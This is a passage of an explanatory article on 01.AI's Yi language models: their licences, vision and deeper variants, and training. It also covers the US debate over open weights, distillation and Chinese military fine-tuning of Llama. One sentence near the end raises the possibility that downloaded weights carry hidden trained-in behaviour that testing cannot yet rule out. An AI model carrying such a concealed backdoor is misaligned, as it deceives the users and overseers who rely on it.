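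On 15 November, one day after Lin's apology, 01.AI announced that it would revise the commercial terms. It has not linked the two events. Version 2.1 of the terms removed 01.AI's power to refuse an applicant. According to the *01.AI Yi Model Commercial License Application* (2023), a company got its licence immediately by completing a form. The licence was nominally permanent, but it lapsed if the company failed to confirm every two years that it wanted to continue.

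Licensees still could not use Yi for military purposes or to develop competing products substantially similar to it, and any service they sold had to add substantial functions of its own. The definition of a derivative also covered distillation, which means training another model on text that Yi had generated. Meta's licence had a comparable restriction, which banned using Llama 2's output, code or weights to improve other models. However, 01.AI's commercial terms gave licensees the rights in the derivatives they made, which answers part of JosephusCheung's complaint.

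One Hugging Face user asked 01.AI to adopt a standard licence, saying that people were avoiding Yi because of its terms. 01.AI nevertheless kept version 2.1 of its licence for its next releases, including Yi-9B and Yi-VL-34B.

Apache 2.0 removed the registration requirement and the bans on military use and competing models. It also made the permission irrevocable, whereas 01.AI had reserved the right to revoke it under the old licence. Chen-01AI, a developer-relations specialist at 01.AI, wrote in *update license in readme.md* that the change applied to all Yi models. They also asked developers who had published modified versions to switch, saying Apache 2.0 would allow "more free and flexible use and distribution".

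### Yi-VL and longer texts

On 23 January 2024, 01.AI released Yi-VL, a model that answers questions about images, in 6-billion- and 34-billion-parameter versions. Its image encoder, which 01.AI initialised from CLIP ViT-H/14, divides a picture into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and turns each square into a list of numbers. A small two-layer network, the projection module, converts these lists into the form that the language model uses for tokens. The language model, which 01.AI initialised from Yi-Chat, then processes the image alongside the user's text.

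01.AI trained the combined model in three stages:

| Stage | Image size in pixels | Training examples | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224 × 224 | 100 million image-text pairs | Align the encoder's output with the language model |
| 2 | 448 × 448 | About 24.8 million pairs | Recognise finer detail |
| 3 | 448 × 448 | About 1 million pairs | Hold conversations about images |

In the first stage, 01.AI trained only the encoder and projection module, so the language model kept its abilities while the new parts adapted to it. For the second stage, 01.AI doubled the width and height of the images, which raised the number of squares per image from 256 to 1,024. In the third stage, it trained the whole model, using at most 50,000 examples from each source to keep the mixture balanced.

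Training the larger version of Yi-VL took 128 Nvidia A100 chips about 10 days, or roughly 31,000 chip-hours. If the language model's original pretraining ran on the same chips at 40% of their peak speed, it would have needed about 1.4 million chip-hours. Adding vision took perhaps 2% as much chip time as training the language model, which helps explain why 01.AI could release Yi-VL less than three months after Yi-34B.

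On MMMU, a test of university-level questions that include images, Yi-VL-34B scored 41.6 and OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 55.7. The gap was largest in business (33.3 against 64.3) and smallest in engineering (36.0 against 41.7). 01.AI claimed first place among open models. In the company's own table, Yi-VL-34B was less than one point ahead of Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Plus.

01.AI also improved the version of Yi-34B that can read 200,000 tokens. It continued pretraining on 5 billion tokens that included more long documents, and in March 2024 reported that the model's score on a "needle in a haystack" test had risen from 89.3% to 99.8%. In this test, the model has to find one sentence hidden in a long document. *Yi* describes such retrieval as relatively easy, and it is much easier than reasoning about a whole book. The long-text version did almost as well as the original on the short questions in MMLU,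 scoring 75.6 against 76.3.

### Yi-9B

01.AI made Yi-9B, released on 6 March 2024, by enlarging Yi-6B. It copied 16 of the smaller model's 32 layers and inserted the copies after the originals, which made 48 layers. It then continued pretraining on about 800 billion tokens, roughly 70% of them newly collected, with more code towards the end.

Copying layers might seem likely to ruin a model, since each layer would receive input that it never saw in training. 01.AI checked for this by measuring the cosine similarity between the numbers entering a layer, $x$, and those leaving it, $y$:

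$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means that the two lists point in exactly the same direction. For the added layers the value was close to 1, so each copy changed its input only slightly. The scores confirm that copying did little damage, and also that it brought little benefit until 01.AI resumed training:

| Test | Yi-6B | Copied layers, no new training | Yi-9B | Yi-34B |
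|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.2 | 63.0 | 68.4 | 76.3 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 32.5 | 31.3 | 52.3 | 67.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 4.6 | 4.1 | 15.9 | 14.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 15.9 | 12.8 | 39.0 | 23.2 |
| MBPP (programming) | 26.3 | 25.8 | 54.4 | 41.0 |

Yi-9B beat Yi-34B on both programming tests with about a quarter of the parameters. This supports 01.AI's earlier reasoning that it could leave most code out of the original training data and add coding ability later. The results are weaker evidence that the extra layers helped. 01.AI presents them as confirming that making the model deeper works, but it does not report training the original Yi-6B on the same 800 billion tokens, so the new data could account for most of the improvement.

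### Yi-1.5

01.AI released Yi-1.5 on 13 May 2024 with 6, 9 and 34 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 licence from the start. The company had continued pretraining the existing Yi models on another 500 billion tokens, for a stated total of 3.6 trillion. For the 34-billion-parameter model, this took about a sixth as much computation as the original pretraining. 01.AI aimed to improve the models' reasoning and ability to follow instructions, as well as their coding and mathematics, which it had acknowledged as weaknesses in Yi-34B.

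The larger change was in fine-tuning, where 01.AI went from fewer than 10,000 hand-checked dialogues to 3 million examples. Two months before Yi-1.5, *Yi* reported that a small hand-made set had given better results in early experiments than several hundred thousand examples from public sources. At one minute each, checking 3 million examples would take one person about 25 years of full-time work, so 01.AI could hardly have kept checking every example by hand.

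01.AI did not explain the reversal when it released the models. The two results need not conflict, because 3 million well-chosen examples could beat both a small set and a large, carelessly chosen one, particularly for code and mathematics. Outsiders cannot check this because, according to the OSAI Index, 01.AI's paper does not document the fine-tuning data.

01.AI described Yi-1.5-34B-Chat as equal to or better than larger models on most benchmarks. In one outside result, the model scored 52.3% on the leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten answer choices per question. Because the tests differ, comparing this score with Yi-34B's 76.3 on the original MMLU does not show how much the extra training helped. The score is now mainly a record of where 01.AI's open models stood in 2024, before the company moved away from training its own models.

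## Whether American open weights help Chinese labs

Three months after developers noticed the renamed tensors, the New York Times used Yi-34B to argue that Chinese AI depended on American technology, in an article of 21 February 2024 titled *China's Rush to Dominate A.I. Comes With a Twist*. The Times wrote that some of 01.AI's technology came from Llama and that the company had built on it by training with new data, a passage that EleutherAI disputed. 01.AI started from Llama's code and very probably trained its own weights, but a reader of the passage could easily conclude that it had started from Meta's finished model.

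President Biden had asked the Commerce Department to assess the risks and benefits of open weights, and the department's telecommunications agency published its assessment in July as NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, the chapter on foreign rivals, argued that open weights could let those countries produce strong models without investing as much in chips. Its only citation for that sentence is the Times article.

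Yi-34B is a bad example of this. 01.AI still had to pay for a full pretraining run.

### The case for restriction

The stronger argument is that publishing finished weights undercuts American chip controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, partly to slow the development of military AI. Training a model takes months on those chips, so a company that publishes the weights gives away something the controls are meant to make expensive. NTIA adds that a rival can spend the savings on products or on training engineers. The rival can also run the model on its own computers, where the American developer can't see how it is being used.

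Rivals may also learn from the design. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told NTIA that leading Chinese labs had used Llama's architecture and training process to build models that performed about as well as Llama.

Some of the best evidence for this side comes from Chinese developers. In July 2024, Tobin and Metz interviewed a dozen technologists and researchers at Chinese companies for *China closing the AI gap with the rest of the world*, and they called open-source technology a key reason for the country's fast progress. OpenAI blocked access from China that month. According to The Star's *China is spending billions to become an AI superpower* (2025), Chinese programmers turned to open models instead, which at the time mostly meant Meta's. This is good evidence that Llama helped people build applications, but weaker evidence that it helped labs train their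 own models.

The ENFORCE Act, a 2024 bill in Congress, would have made it easier for the White House to control exports of American AI software, but it never became law. In 2025 Senator Josh Hawley proposed banning AI exports to China altogether.

### The case for openness

Meta (2024) argued the opposite in its submission to NTIA. It said that other countries already had strong models, so an American restriction would remove only American models from the market, and developers elsewhere would build on other countries' models. It added that if the United States kept publishing its models, they could become the standard and spread American values. Meta compared restriction to the old export controls on encryption in web browsers, many of which the government eventually dropped.

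Meta had an obvious interest, since it benefits when other people's software is compatible with its models. Its submission also supports part of its opponents' argument, because it says open source gives developers foundations they could not otherwise afford and offers no reason why this would be true for American developers but not Chinese ones.

EleutherAI's point about published methods does not depend on Meta's motives. Withholding Llama 2 would not have withheld them.

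After reading 332 public comments, NTIA concluded that the evidence didn't justify restrictions but didn't rule out future ones. It recommended monitoring, and said that how much American open models help rival countries is "unknown". It also wanted the government to track how long open models take to match the best closed ones, because open weights are less useful to a rival the further they lag behind. Commenters estimated the lag at about six months to a year and a half.

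Washington has broadly kept this approach. The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) favours American open models and says they could become global standards. According to Fudan University's summary, the plan also aims to export the whole American AI stack, from hardware to applications, to allies and partners.

### What LLaMA saved 01.AI

A company can build on another's technology in several ways, and they save very different amounts of work:

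| What the company uses | What it gets | What it still has to supply | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers | Methods | Code, data and a full training run | Most language models |
| Open code | A tested design that existing tools support | Data and a full training run | Yi-34B |
| Open weights | A finished model | A small dataset and a short fine-tuning run | ChatBIT, described below |
| A closed model's answers | Examples of better behaviour | A capable model of its own to train on them | The distillation that US agencies allege |

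It is unclear how much later Yi would have appeared without LLaMA. The model definition is a few hundred lines of code, which a good engineer could write from the papers in days. Becoming confident in the design would have taken longer. Without LLaMA, 01.AI would have needed to compare options in more small training runs or copy another model. It could have copied EleutherAI's 20-billion-parameter model, which used rotary position embeddings and was published with its training code in 2022, or the first Falcon models, which an institute in Abu Dhabi released in 2023.

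A reasonable guess is that LLaMA saved 01.AI between a few weeks and three months. That is a long time for a company that had a product four months after writing its first code, but short compared with the lags that NTIA's commenters described. The main training run would have taken just as long without LLaMA. The 1.4 million chip-hours estimated earlier would take about 58 days on 1,000 Nvidia A100 chips.

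01.AI trained Yi-VL on Nvidia A100s, and several parts of Yi's design came from Google's researchers. The Times was right that 01.AI depended on American technology if that term includes Nvidia's hardware and Google's papers, but a ban on open weights would have affected neither.

01.AI could confirm or correct this guess by publishing its engineering records from June to October 2023, which should show how many designs it tested and when its first full training run began. Outsiders could compare how long labs with and without LLaMA's design took to produce a competitive model, but that would be weaker evidence, because the labs in the biggest hurry probably had the most reason to choose a proven design.

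### Llama's weights in Chinese military research

Other Chinese groups did use Meta's weights. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (Reuters, November 2024) described ChatBIT, whose developers included researchers at the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research institute. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for military questions, using about 100,000 dialogue records.

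If each record averaged 500 tokens, the military data totaled 50 million tokens, compared with the 2 trillion Meta had used to pretrain the model. One pass through the military data would have taken about one 40,000th of the computation Meta had used for pretraining. Supporters of restriction worry about this saving. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce them.

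It is harder to determine what the researchers gained from Llama in particular. NTIA recommends judging open models by their "marginal risk", meaning the risk they add beyond what people could do without them. By the end of 2023, Chinese developers could also download Qwen-14B, which is about the same size as the researchers' Llama model, or Yi-34B, which is larger. If Qwen-14B were fine-tuned on the same records and did about as well on the same tests, that would show that Llama had added little. Judging the military danger would also require knowing whether any unit ever used ChatBIT, which the research alone does not establish.

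### Distillation

Much of the argument in 2026 concerns distillation, in which a developer sends many prompts to a stronger model through its ordinary paid service, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. A company that keeps its weights secret can therefore still lose some of its advantage to a customer.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to build competitors, but distillation is common and not in itself illegal. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in July talks.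 An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch and so lets Chinese labs partly evade the chip controls. He thinks it can bring them within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it, and considers the release of open weights "far less relevant". Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in a crackdown on distillation. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from 25 companies and organisations, defends distillation as a normal way to improve models and asks for narrow legal remedies against unlawful extraction.

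A lab can also combine distillation with open weights. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, from the American company Meta, on answers from its own stronger model, R1, and published the result.

The American companies could settle part of this by publishing how many answers the accused labs collected and on what subjects. To measure how much the answers helped, someone would have to train two copies of the same base model, one with the collected answers and one without, and compare them. Chinese labs have published enough base models for an American lab to run this experiment itself.

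### Borrowing in the other direction

Western developers began building on Yi-34B's weights almost as soon as the model came out, whereas 01.AI had used LLaMA's architecture but not its weights. Hartford, who had asked for the renaming, released a fine-tuned version called Dolphin in November 2023, and the American group Nous Research released another. In January 2024 the largest version of LLaVA-NeXT, an image-reading model developed partly at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, used Nous's later version of Yi-34B to process language.

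A few months later, a Stanford team claimed that its model, Llama 3-V, outperformed other leading models. A Chinese researcher noticed that it was based on a Chinese model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Tobin and Metz called this the reverse of the 01.AI controversy, though the Chinese model was itself built on Meta's Llama 3. In the same article, Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, warned that such cases could become normal if American regulators limited open source and Chinese models became the standard.

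Chinese models took the lead even though the United States had not limited open weights. DW reported that Alibaba's Qwen family had reached about 700 million downloads and overtaken Llama, and that developers had made more than 180,000 versions of its models by the Qwen team's count. This weakens Meta's argument, since years of American openness did not keep American models the standard. It also weakens the case for restriction, because a Chinese lab that can download Qwen or DeepSeek has little need for an American open model.

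In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which competed with Anthropic's Fable 5 on some coding tests. According to *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a million output tokens cost $15 from Kimi K3 and $50 from Fable 5. The same amount cost 87 cents from DeepSeek V4. American companies such as the coding startup Cursor were turning to Chinese models to save money. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, uses Kimi K3 for many everyday tasks. He said in the Associated Press' *Meet the American techies* (2026) that the open frontier was becoming "increasingly Chinese-built".

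Fewer people can run these models now that they are so much larger. IT之家's *李开复：中国开源大模型让美国人很担忧* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take up about 1.4 terabytes, roughly 80 times as much as Yi-34B's, so Kimi K3 needs a cluster of servers, while Yi-34B can run on one consumer graphics card.

The debate in Washington has therefore shifted from whether Americans should publish weights to whether they should use Chinese ones. In July the White House reportedly considered requiring American companies that use Chinese models to guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that the fears behind this include Chinese surveillance and the failure of American AI companies.

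Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the idea that Chinese models give Beijing a back door a misconception, because users can download and customise them. Running a model on one's own servers keeps data away from its developer, but the weights could still have hidden behaviour trained into them, and no test can yet rule that out with certainty. Outside testers could at least search the most widely used Chinese models for such behaviour and publish what they find.

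Nvidia's letter, published on 24 July, argues against restricting open weights and doesn't mention China. Meta and Microsoft signed it, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI soon did too, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier lab that declined. Amodei also opposes a ban, because he thinks people planning cyberattacks or biological attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants chip controls, action against distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

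The companies in this debate have a commercial interest in its outcome. Huang told Axios that more use of AI, wherever it comes from, means more sales for Nvidia. Makers of closed models gain if open ones face closer scrutiny. *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (Axios, 2026) reports a warning from the Trump adviser David Sacks that this could become regulatory capture, with safety rules protecting the largest companies. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, doubts the sincerity of nearly everyone involved.

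In 2023, 01.AI had to compare itself with an American open model. Amazon released an open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026 and pitched it as an American alternative to Chinese models. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests.

### 01.AI without its own models

01.AI no longer takes part in that contest. Lee told 宋 (2026), in *对话李开复*, an interview for the Chinese business site Huxiu, that training base models is a war of resources that a few companies will win. 01.AI considered how much money it would need to come first and how likely it was to succeed, then chose another business. Stanciuc (2026), in *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure*, says 01.AI conceded around the time of DeepSeek's rise.

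Lee now compares the company to Palantir, the American firm that builds data and decision systems for governments and large businesses. Huxiu reports orders of about 500 million yuan in 2025 and contracts worth 1.5 billion yuan for 2026, although in one of its questions it treats the 1.5 billion as a target. 01.AI plans to list its shares in Hong Kong in 2027.

In September 2026, 01.AI's public platform stopped offering model trials and developer access. According to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment* (2026), the company now adapts the open-weight models DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM for business customers and earns about half its revenue outside China. Although these models are Chinese, the Times's 2023 description of 01.AI as a company taking someone else's model and adding to it fits much better now.

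Lee remains one of the best-known advocates of Chinese open models. In 凤凰网's *李开复：中国AI将赢得全球覆盖战，靠开源和极致效率* (2026), he compared OpenAI and Anthropic to Apple, and Chinese companies to Google, whose Android won more users by being cheaper and nearly as good. In November, he said in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *'Chinese companies are born to make money'* (2026) that Chinese open-weight models were six to twelve months behind the leading American ones and that the United States was still "way ahead" on breakthroughs.

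Lee also rejected the idea that China's open releases are part of an organised government effort to compete with America. He said Chinese companies publish weights because they compete with one another and want to make money for their investors. This is plausible, since a cheap and widely used model is a good way for a latecomer to win customers. But those investors often include the state. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that investors with government ties took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, and 01.AI had announced an investment of hundreds of millions of yuan from state-backed funds in Hangzhou two weeks before the interview was published. State investment does not prove that the state decides what companies release. The investment agreements would be better evidence, particularly any clause that requires or rewards publishing weights.
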